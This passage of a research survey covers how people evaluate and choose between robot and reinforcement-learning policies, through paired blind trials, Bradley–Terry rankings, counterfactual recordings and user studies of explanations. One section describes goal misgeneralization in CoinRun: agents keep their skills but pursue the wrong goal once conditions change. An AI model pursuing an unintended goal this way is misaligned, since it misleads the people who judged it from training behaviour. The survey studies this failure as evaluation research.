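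Because evaluators don't know which policies they have, they can't favour their own laboratory's policy or set a task that suits it.

In 11% of trials, the preference didn't match the progress scores. Sometimes both policies had the same score and the evaluator still preferred one. In one trial, both finished the task, but one dropped the object on the way and had to pick it up again. A preference can reflect such differences without anyone writing a scoring rule for them.

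Atreya and colleagues also gave the written explanations to a language model, which produced a report on each policy. Unlike SySLLM's descriptions, these reports compare a policy with its rivals on each type of task and link many of their claims to recordings. The researchers checked the report on the strongest policy and found that the policy's win rates supported most of the comparisons.

### From single verdicts to a ranking

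A ranking has to combine verdicts on many different pairs. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a score θ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

A computer finds the scores that best fit the recorded preferences. Suppose policy A wins 30 of 40 trials against B, and B wins 20 of 30 against C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the gaps in score are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The gap between A and C is then 1.79, so the model predicts that A would win 86% of trials against C, even though no trial compared them directly.

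That prediction can fail if C is good at the tasks where A is weak. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for each task's difficulty and for how well each policy suits it. Their version ranked the policies more accurately than the plain model.

The scores also show how much one person can learn from trying both policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lists Bradley–Terry scores for 15 policies from RoboArena. In the table below, a person tries both policies on some number of tasks and picks the one that wins more of them. The choice counts as correct if evaluators prefer that policy more often. The table treats the scores as exact and ignores ties.

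| Policies compared | Gap in score | Correct after 1 task | After 25 tasks | After 101 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 and π0-FAST | 0.14 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| π0-FAST and π0 | 0.64 | 65% | 95% | 99.9% |
| π0-FAST and PG-Bin | 4.03 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

One trial is enough to reject a very bad policy, but between two good ones it is little better than a coin toss.

The Bradley–Terry model always produces a complete order, even when the data don't support one. The policy FB-195k ranked fourth of the 15 based on eight comparisons. Its score was 0.43 ± 0.74, a range that includes the scores of every policy from second place to fourteenth.

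Badithela and colleagues propose a method that leaves such cases undecided and limits the chance of any error in the whole ranking, here to 10%. Using all the data on the original seven policies, it ranked four of them in the order π0-FAST, PG-Diff, π0, PG-Bin. It couldn't rank the other three against each other or against the top two.

They also describe some Bradley–Terry rankings as wrong, including one that put PG-Diff above π0-FAST. But their method ranks policies by average progress, while the Bradley–Terry model ranks them by people's preferences. In some of these apparent errors, people may have preferred a policy that made slightly less progress.

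### Agreement with other tests

Atreya and colleagues checked their ranking by having evaluators also run the other five policies on every task. They then ranked the policies by average progress across all 612 comparisons, which included 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired trials matched this full ranking better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a close match.

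This check favours RoboArena because the full ranking covers the same tasks as the paired trials, and two in every seven of its attempts come from those trials. The conventional test used other tasks. The result shows that people can rank seven policies well without running all seven on every task, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in a new kitchen.

Including one very weak policy also makes a test's agreement with real performance look better than it is. PG-Bin averaged about 5% progress and the other six policies between 35% and 46%, so almost any test will rank PG-Bin last. Badithela and colleagues predicted the results with a world model, a neural network that generates video of the outcome of a robot's actions. The predictions correlated well with real performance across all seven policies, but without PG-Bin the correlation was only 0.05. Twenty real attempts per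 policy were also a poor guide to the order of those six.

Other simulations have agreed with RoboArena more closely:

- *RoboLab* (2026) reports the same order for four policies. A random order would match one time in 24.
- *MESA* (2026) found broadly the same order, with one pair reversed, after retraining the policies on its own simulated data.
- *RoboWorld* (2026) used a different world model and reports a rank correlation of 0.97 across eight policies, where 1 would mean an identical order.

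If a simulator is reliable, a buyer can run far more trials in it than on a real robot. But the buyer would first need enough real trials to know that the simulator is reliable for the two policies being compared.

### The choice of tasks

When people set their own tasks, no algorithm has to pick which moments to show them, but the result depends on the tasks they choose. *RoboColosseum*, a larger project by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), shows how much this choice can matter. Paid operators ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They compared eight systems, three of them general-purpose language models, on several types of robot.

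The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs. On a cheap arm called the SO-101, they agreed on only 59%, where 50% would be expected by chance.

In a separate test, the researchers trained five of the policies on 100 demonstrations of each new task. Two of them had opposite strengths. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker in 22 of 25 attempts. A person who tried only one of these tasks would pick the wrong policy for the other. If 60% of someone's jobs are like the drawer and the rest are like the marker, LingBot-VLA v2 would complete 60% of all the jobs and MolmoAct2 35%. If only 30% are like the drawer, LingBot-VLA v2 would complete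 30% and MolmoAct2 62%.

Rankings also changed with the extra training. On the three types of robot where the researchers could compare rankings with and without it, only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept their order. On one type, π0.5 went from last of the five to first. The tasks and scoring changed too, so training may not be the only cause. Still, someone who plans to train a policy for a particular job should try the policies after that training.

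Difficulty matters as well, because a task that both policies fail can't separate them. Nguyen and colleagues model the chance that policy *p* succeeds at task *t* as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_p-\beta_t)}},$$

where θ is the policy's ability and β is the task's difficulty. Take two policies with abilities 0 and 1. On a task of difficulty 0.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, and exactly one of them succeeds in 53% of trials. On a task of difficulty 4, they succeed 2% and 5% of the time, and exactly one succeeds in only 6% of trials. In the actual trials, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Progress scores help here, since one policy may get much further than the other before it fails.

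### Good enough to prefer, good enough to use

A trial shows the failures that two policies share, which disagreement clips do not. In the *RoboColosseum* comparisons, MolmoAct2 had the best estimated results of the five specialized robot policies in all six task categories, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, depending on the category. An evaluator who watched MolmoAct2 and a rival both fail could be right to prefer MolmoAct2 and also right not to rely on either.

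A few trials are much less useful for finding rare failures. If one ride in 200 involves a dangerous mistake, the commuter has a 95% chance of taking ten rides without seeing one. Reliably comparing the crash rates of the two highway policies from the critical-states experiment would take over a million steps with each policy.

Finding a failure this way can also be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one policy on a task after a single attempt, and another after nine, because continuing was unsafe. RoboArena gives each new policy to a trained tester, who can step in quickly, before other evaluators get it. A passenger on a test ride does not have this protection.

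Trials with physical robots are also slow and expensive. *RoboColosseum* used up to 30 full-time operators and needed about 1,100 comparisons for the order of pairs to agree 90% with the final ranking, and about 4,750 for 95%. Concentrating on the pairs whose order was most uncertain cut the 90% figure to 400–500. This method helps an organization ranking eight systems, but not a buyer choosing between two, because there is only one pair to test.

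### Playing alongside an agent

People notice some qualities of an agent only by working with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people play a game with an agent as their teammate. Targets worth different numbers of points drifted across a circular arena, and the person and the agent each tried to intercept them. The stated goal was the highest possible team score.

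The five agents followed hand-written planning rules rather than learned policies. Each of the 287 participants played for three minutes with each of two agents, rated both and chose the one they preferred to play with. They did this once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15. The agents changed colour between the two parts, so participants had reason to think the agents were new.

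| Agent | How it plays | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the most points and ignores what the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
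| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but takes the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent collected more points than any other agent, but people collected the fewest when they played with it. It was the least popular agent, yet ranking the agents by their own scores would have put it first. A recording of it playing alone would have made it look like an excellent player, because it would have had nobody to take targets from.

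Teams scored little or no worse when the agent was considerate of the person. With many targets, teams with the Omit agent scored at least as well as teams with the Ignorant agent, and with few targets they came a close second. When people had to choose between those two agents, 82% picked Omit with few targets and 71% with many.

Mayer and colleagues investigated what drove people's choices using a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one agent over another are a weighted sum of the differences between them. Neither the agent's score nor the person's own had a clear effect. People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that didn't take targets the person was already chasing. These measurements predicted 62% of choices. Ratings of the agents, such as whether they were fun to play with, predicted 84% with few targets and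 81% with many.

The researchers conclude that people dislike unequal scores, but one comparison in their data counts against this. The Delay agent is the Omit agent with pauses added to bring its score closer to the person's. If people mainly wanted equal scores, they should have preferred Delay. Instead, 77% chose Omit over Delay with few targets, and 65% did with many. Only about 29 people compared each pair, so the second figure could be due to chance. People may instead object to agents that get in their way, and those agents also tend to outscore them.

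When there were few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent scored highest, yet 82% of the people who could have chosen it chose the Bottom-Feeder instead. They gave up points, which went against the game's stated goal, but their choice was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had asked which agent they preferred to play with, and the screen had shown the team's score throughout. Someone who plays for enjoyment can reasonably give up some points to have a larger part in the game. The same choice would be hard to defend in a rescue operation, where the score might stand for people saved.

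Participants received a flat $5, so a lower score didn't reduce their pay. Paying them by team score would show how much pay they would give up for a considerate teammate.

### Comparing many recordings at once

Watching attempts in pairs takes time, even on recordings. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing whole groups of recordings, though it is meant for training a policy from people's preferences rather than choosing between finished ones. A program sorts clips of the agent's behaviour into clusters of similar movements and arranges them in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

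Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. They were teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right.

| Measure | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that were wrong by the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the resulting policy | 648 | 1,043 |

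The system turns one verdict on two groups into several preferences, so the increase in preferences is less impressive than it looks. For example, a verdict on groups of five and three clips counts as five preferences. The groupwise interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions, which could easily be chance, and the difference in reward was not statistically significant. The 69% improvement that the paper highlights comes from simulated users. Participants found the groupwise interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and some said it took more mental effort.

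The same chart could help someone choose between two policies. If it held 100 recordings of each car, coloured by policy, a cluster of late braking with 12 clips from one car and two from the other would show what the difference looks like and how often it occurs. Nobody has tested the interface for this purpose. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend using it with fewer than 200 recordings at a time, so it would still miss most rare failures.

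## Recordings from starting points the agent did not meet in training

Someone who compares two policies by watching recordings, rather than by running them, usually can't test them in the conditions where they plan to use them, because the recordings come from the environment where the developer trained the policies. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) proposes moving the agent somewhere it wouldn't have gone by itself and recording what it does from there.

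### What training clips leave out

Their example is a grid with four connected rooms. In training, the agent always starts in the top left room and takes nearly the same path to the goal. When deployed, it starts in the top right room. If no training recording shows the agent in that room, no method of selecting clips from those recordings can show what it does there.

The same thing can happen with the six-square grid. Suppose policies A and B always start in one of the top corners in training. Both step sideways into the goal every time, so their recordings are identical. DISAGREEMENTS also finds no difference, because it checks only the states that one of the agents reaches. But from the bottom left corner, policy A reaches the goal and policy B falls into the pit.

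Trained agents can also differ in this hidden way. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Agents did much better if 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Recordings of the two kinds of agent on ordinary levels would probably look much the same, since both run to the right and get the coin.

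Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a loss of ability, as when an agent gets stuck. A viewer can easily spot a stuck agent, but may think an agent is very capable if it clears every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

Earlier training can also leave differences between agents that recordings from later training don't show. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage often persisted, so two agents that finished training on the same object could make different choices in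 a new maze.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, however. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. If other agents are this consistent, people could watch a modest number of recordings from unfamiliar conditions and learn a lot about how an agent would behave in others.

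### Moving the agent before recording

Frost and colleagues make their recordings as follows:

1. They run the policy in its training environment and pause it at a random point.
2. A second policy, the *exploratory policy*, takes control for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent to a state it doesn't usually reach.
3. The original policy takes over again and continues to the end of the episode.
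4. People watch a selection of these last stretches.

The new starting points are called *counterfactual states* because the recordings show what the policy would do if it started there. On the six-square grid, the exploratory policy could move the robot down from the top left corner. From that lower square, only policy A would reach the goal, so the two policies' recordings would no longer be identical.

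An agent that gets to its starting point by making legal moves can only start from a reachable state. Placing it directly in a random state might seem simpler, but many states that a simulator can represent could never occur, such as a car halfway through a wall.

Ideally, the exploratory policy would produce the same mix of starting states that the agent will meet in use. The recordings would then be typical of the agent's behaviour in use, provided the environment also responds to actions in the same way. Since developers rarely know that mix, Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states equally. This default is sensible but inefficient. If a map has 100 equally likely areas and the commuter cares about one of them, ten random clips have about a 90% chance of missing it. When the user knows which states are likely, the researchers suggest concentrating on those.

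They also suggest choosing among the recordings by how critical their states are, but the policy's own value estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. Witty, Lee and colleagues had already tested agents in a similar way on Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They made an agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or put it into the middle of a game played by a person or another agent, and then let it continue. The agent consistently overestimated how well it would do from these states, although its estimates in normal play were about right. Witty and colleagues measured the agents' performance and did not test whether people understood the agents.

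### Five kinds of change

Frost and colleagues consider two sources of distribution shift. The agent may start in different states, or the environment's *dynamics* (the rules that determine what happens after each action) may change. They describe five cases. The driving examples here are invented.

| What changes | Driving example | Should the recordings help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training | A street on the training map that the car's usual routes avoid | Yes |
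| It starts somewhere it could not have reached | A city that isn't on the map | Probably not |
| The layout changes slightly, but the agent hardly registers this | A familiar street with a fence removed | Yes, if the car drives as though the fence were still there |
| The dynamics change everywhere | Ice on every road | Probably not |
| The dynamics change in a few places | One icy bend | They can't predict the skid, but they can show what the car does after it |

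In the six-square grid, the right-hand side would be an unreachable start if every training episode began in the top left. No exploratory policy could get the robot there, because the goal and the pit both end the episode.

This method would also miss the difference that a misplaced coin reveals in CoinRun, one of the clearest known cases of agents that behave alike in training but not in use. An exploratory policy can move the character around the level, but it can't move the coin. Wherever it left the character, both kinds of agent would still run right and find the coin at the end.

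The case of the slightly altered layout depends on an assumption that is hard to check in advance. In Amidar, the player scores points by travelling along line segments for the first time. When Witty and colleagues marked one segment as already travelled, an agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten. A viewer would have had no reason to expect this drop, as the change left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level.

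A change can also affect only the reward, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats separately from a change in dynamics. Suppose the commuter starts to care more about a smooth ride than a fast one. A finished policy will drive exactly as before, so the old recordings are still good evidence of what it will do, and the commuter only has to judge them by a different standard.

A developer can edit the scene to make changes that an exploratory policy can't produce. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an image editor to add toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects to pictures of a robot's table. A video model then generated video of how each policy would control the robot in the edited scenes. The team recreated these scenes with real objects and tested five policies in them. The policies' predicted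 success rates correlated strongly with the real ones when the background changed or there were extra toys on the table. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly, which made them harder to tell apart.

The generated videos also showed how policies failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

### A test with four rooms

Frost and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person watched ten recordings of a policy and then answered ten questions about it. One group saw random recordings that started in the usual room. Another saw recordings that started in the same room and included the policy's most critical states, as measured by entropy. A third saw recordings that started from counterfactual states.

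In one task, people saw the agent in a different room and had to pick its true continuation from three videos. The researchers had designed the other two policies by hand. One always succeeded, and the other failed in a visibly different way from the real policy. The real policy usually succeeded from the room where it had trained and usually failed from the test room. (The paper names the test room as the bottom right in one place and the top right in others.)

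In the other task, people predicted whether a policy would succeed from each of several starting points across all four rooms. The researchers used two policies, one that could succeed only from the top left room and one only from the bottom right.

| Recordings shown | Picked the true continuation | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63.15% | 19 |
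| Critical states | 14.58% | 10 | 64.11% | 17 |
| Counterfactual states | 36.38% | 10 | 69.04% | 21 |
| Expected from guessing | 33.3% | | 50% | |

Counterfactual states had a statistically significant advantage over the other two formats on the first task (p < 0.05, one-sided), but the groups did not differ significantly on the second.

The 4% is more striking than the 36%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the random recordings seem to have misled people. Participants had watched the agent do well from its usual room, so they presumably chose the video in which it succeeded again. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The low score also depends on the test room, because the same assumption would have produced mostly correct answers in a room where the agent succeeded.

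Counterfactual recordings apparently stopped most people from making this mistake, but there is little sign that people learned from them what the policy does. If all ten people answered all ten questions, and their answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 36.38% would run from about 27% to 46%, and the score expected from guessing is well inside that range. The average could also hide large differences between people. For example, it would be almost the same if three people got everything right and seven got 9% right.

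This is disappointing because, of the three groups, only the counterfactual group had seen the agent in the test room. But if the starting points were spread evenly over four rooms of equal size, only two or three of the ten recordings would have begun in that room. Participants had to notice those recordings, remember how the agent failed, and distinguish that from another kind of failure.

The prediction task results are weaker than they look. Each policy could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would have been right at least 75% of the time. All three groups did worse. The difference of about six points between counterfactual and random recordings is also very uncertain. If the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −3 to 15 points, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

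The exploratory policy was hand-coded to pick a reachable square at random and walk there. In such a small grid, placing the agent on a random reachable square would have given nearly the same recordings. The experiment therefore tested whether varied starting points help people, but not whether a learned exploratory policy could find them in a more complicated environment. If a learned policy never opened a certain door, the recordings would leave out the room behind it without viewers knowing.

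Participants also judged one policy at a time, although they could have been asked to choose between the two policies in the prediction task. Someone who saw both start from the top left would prefer the one that succeeds there, which would be the wrong choice if the agent were going to start in the bottom right. Counterfactual recordings could correct that mistake. A direct test would start both policies from the same counterfactual states and show them side by side, much as *Assessing Policy Updates* did with boards on which people hadn't given feedback.

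### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use counterfactual recordings to explain why an agent took one path and not another. They start by ranking complete *trajectories*, the sequences of states and actions in each episode. Each step's score is the state importance used in HIGHLIGHTS, multiplied by a term meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal:

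$$I(s)=\left(\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)\right)\times\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

Here *V* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a state. If the gap between the best and worst actions is 10 and the state is worth 80% as much as the final state, the step scores 8. The trajectory's score is the average of its step scores.

The researchers select the trajectory with the best outcome from the highest-ranked ones. They then return to each state along it, force the agent to take a different action and let the policy continue. If all these alternatives turn out worse, that is evidence that the original trajectory was good.

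The researchers tested the new score on recordings collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five ranked by the Q-value gap alone had an average reward of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the top five took 68.8 steps with the new score and 70.0 with the Q-value gap alone. In both games, every alternative to the path chosen with the new score was worse than that path, while some alternatives to the path chosen with the Q-value gap alone were better.

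In Acrobot, each step gives a reward of −1, so an accurate value estimate would be about −50 for a state 50 steps from the end and close to zero near the end. This makes the ratio in the goal term largest far from the goal, when it is meant to be largest near it.

All of these tests were automated, without human participants. The alternatives also begin one action away from a path the agent has already taken, so they are less likely than Frost and colleagues' recordings to show an unfamiliar room.

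Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful when all the recordings come from a fully trained agent, because most of them are about equally good. A person choosing between two finished policies has recordings of this kind. Selecting the best outcome would also hide the failures that person needs to see. If one lander crashes in 1% of attempts and another in 30%, the best trajectory of each could still be a perfect landing.

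## Tests of how finely people can tell agents apart

A viewer who sees a fair sample of attempts can easily tell a lander that crashes 1% of the time from one that crashes 30%, but telling 1% from 2% is much harder. Most experiments on choosing between agents used only two or three of them, so they show whether people could distinguish those particular agents but not how small a difference people can detect. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, proposed measuring this directly. They call it *explanation resolution*, after the resolution of a microscope, the shortest distance at which two points still look separate. People can tell an expert from a beginner with a low-resolution explanation, but they need a high-resolution one to tell two experts apart.

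Measuring how finely people can tell agents apart requires a set of agents whose true ranking is known, including some that are nearly equal. It also requires a task that provides more information than a single choice between two agents.

### Damaging one agent to make six

The researchers trained one agent to play a larger version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), on a board nine squares by four, where a player needs four in a row to win. For every square, the agent's neural network estimates the chances of winning, losing and drawing after a move there. The agent scores each square by subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning, then picks one with the highest score or close to it.

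The researchers made weaker agents by copying the network and adding random noise to the weights in one of its six layers. Using four amounts of noise in each layer gave 24 "mutants", and they kept five that were spread fairly evenly in strength. The original agent and the five mutants then played 1,000 games against each of the others.

| Agent | Noise (standard deviation) and layer | Games won out of 5,000 | Games won against a random player |
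|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 in layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 in layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 in layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 in layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 in layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

This takes little compute, because the mutants need no training, and it works for almost any neural network. But a researcher can't directly set a mutant's skill. Agents 4, 5 and 6 came from adding the same amount of noise to different layers, and only the tournament showed how good each one was.

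Even the tournament ranking is somewhat debatable. Agent 5 beat the random player more often than agent 4 did. Agent 3 won only 526 of its 1,000 games against agent 4, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.1). Agent 3 ranks higher than agent 4 because it did much better against agents 1, 2 and 5, although agent 4 did better against agent 6.

Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may not resemble the systematic errors of real systems. For example, the worse of the two highway policies failed in a few simple traffic situations. Noise in a whole layer probably disturbs many decisions at once, so its effects may be easier to notice.

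### Ranking the agents in two hours

Ten people took part, one at a time, and had up to two hours to rank the six agents from best to worst. They chose which two agents would play, stepped through the game while thinking aloud, answered written questions about it and rated both players. Then they either watched another game or submitted a ranking. During a game, they could switch between three displays of one agent's scores:

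- *Scores Through-Time* adds a column for each move, showing the agent's score for every square at that point.
- *Scores On-the-Board* gives each square its own small chart of how its score changed during the game.
- *Scores Best-to-Worst* sorts the squares by score for each move, so a viewer can see whether one square stood out.

The researchers scored each ranking by how far every agent was from its true place:

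$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left|\text{rank given to agent } i-\text{true rank of agent } i\right|$$

They also counted how many agents were in the right place. If someone submits the order 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6, agent 4 is two places too high and agents 2 and 3 are each one place too low, so the loss is 4 and three agents are in the right place. The order 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a loss of 10 and no agent in the right place, although 10 of the 15 pairs are in the right order.

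Participants had an average loss of 4, compared with 11.7 for a random order and 18 for the reverse of the true order. (The paper prints one person's loss as 4, but the individual errors add up to 6.) Two people got the whole order right, which a random guess would do one time in 720. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst correctly, but only three placed agent 3 correctly and three placed agent 4 correctly.

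These losses give only a range for choice accuracy. Across all ten rankings, between 79% and 87% of pairs must have been in the right order.

### The displays or the results?

Participants saw the agent's scores and who won each game. In the tournament, the better agent won about 84% of games. Someone who ignored the displays, watched one game between each pair and picked the winner would choose correctly about 84% of the time. This would take 15 games, and participants watched about 11 on average. Since no group watched the games without the displays, the study doesn't show that the displays helped.

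The most successful participants seem to have relied mainly on game results. Four people watched many games, typically for about three minutes each, and had an average loss of 2. Both perfect rankings came from this group, and its members often answered "nothing" or gave no answer when asked what in the display had helped them. Five others studied fewer games for longer and had an average loss of 5.6.

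Upsets may explain some of this difference. One person with a perfect ranking watched 34 games, and the weaker agent won about a quarter of them. This person saw the worst agent beat the best once, but also saw the best beat the worst four times. Another participant saw the best agent only once, in a game it lost, and ranked it far too low. The comparison is only suggestive because there were ten participants and they chose their own approach.

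The displays did reveal some faults. One participant noticed that agent 3 kept giving low scores to obvious defensive moves. But the noise corrupts the numbers that the displays show. Mutants may therefore make such displays look more useful than they would be for an agent whose estimates look sensible even when it makes mistakes.

Another participant set up something close to a controlled experiment. They opened a game for each agent against the same opponent, advanced every game two moves at a time and compared the charts. At first they thought a steep slope in the sorted scores indicated a good agent, but they dropped the idea after seeing how the charts developed.

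Dodge and colleagues grouped participants by the displays they had used most and averaged each group's losses. The averages ranged from 3.5 to 6, but some groups contained one person, and the researchers present this only as a demonstration of how to calculate resolution. To measure it properly, researchers would need to assign displays at random and include a group that saw only the results. They could then report the smallest difference in strength at which people correctly pick the stronger of two agents, say, 75% of the time.

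Letting people declare ties would also help. One participant felt sure of the top and bottom agents but not of those in the middle, and a complete ranking doesn't show that difference in confidence. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) handles the same problem in automatic tests by sorting agents into tiers. An agent starts a new tier only if it is significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier.

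### Naming an agent's goal

People should find it much easier to distinguish agents with different goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for surviving. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life.

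The researchers recruited 100 people on Prolific. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. In each question, they saw a moment in the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then said which of the four goals the agent was pursuing and how confident they were. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What it shows | Correct answers | Answers marked confident or very confident | Correct among those |
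|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| TRD Summarisation | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA | A heat map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

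People beat chance for all four goals only with the video. With the reward summary, they also beat chance overall, but mainly because they identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. With the sentence about the next action, people did well only on the agent that was trying to survive, which they identified 46.5% of the time. They also chose "survive" for 36% of all answers, so part of that success came from a general preference for the option.

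The heat maps misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. Participants presumably expected an agent with a given goal to look at different things from those the network relied on.

Even with the video, people often failed to identify an agent's goal. Of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life, 45 were correct and 21 said it was trying to survive. The agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which may have confused people.

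The video was also the only method that showed the agent moving. An ordinary recording might have worked just as well, but the study didn't include one. The result is therefore good evidence that people learn more about a goal from watching behaviour than from these three other explanations, but it isn't good evidence that this way of choosing the video is better than another.

People were overconfident with every method. They were confident in about half of their answers based on heat maps, and fewer than a quarter of those answers were right. With the sentence about the next action, "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time. Confidence was more informative with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (It was 80% for "very unconfident", but that category had five answers.)

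Participants also rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well they understood the explanation, but neither rating correlated with their accuracy. On a five-point scale, average understanding was 3.56 for the video and 3.50 for the next action, although people did nearly twice as well with the video. The method with the highest accuracy also had the highest ratings, but the reward summary had the lowest ratings despite having the second-highest accuracy.

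### The case for objective measures

Earlier that year, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had set out the reasoning for such a test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that ratings show what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the researcher words the question. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to use tasks with observable results to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

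| Task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Easy to check | May be easy to guess, and says little about long-term behaviour |
| Identify the agent's goal | Easy to score | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Identify its next sub-goal | Suits long episodes | Researchers don't agree on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Say what change to the situation would change the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
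| Complete a task together with the agent | Easy to measure | People may do well without an explanation |

People don't choose between two agents in any of these tasks. Each task also restricts what an explanation can contain. For example, if people have to predict an agent's next action, the explanation can't name that action.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a baseline group that sees no explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action could also serve as a baseline. Towers and colleagues tested such a description. The reward summary did about six points better than the description and the heat map about six points worse, but either difference could be due to chance.

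Studies of other kinds of AI also cast doubt on people's ratings of explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI system's outputs and rated the explanations on five questions. The ratings correlated strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83, but no more than 0.24 with how accurately people predicted the outputs. All five questions seem to have measured roughly the same general impression. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with the Pac-Man clips, and so was satisfaction in the policy-update experiment.

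There is a reasonable case for keeping ratings too, because they can measure whether people find an explanation acceptable and how much effort it takes. An explanation can't help people who won't use it, however good its resolution. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants, for example, refused to use the On-the-Board display because it looked too busy. Response time is an objective sign of effort, but Gyevnar and Towers describe it as very noisy.

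They accept that researchers should collect ratings alongside objective results. For instance, a researcher can detect overconfidence only by measuring both a person's confidence and their accuracy.

### Trust on a five-point scale

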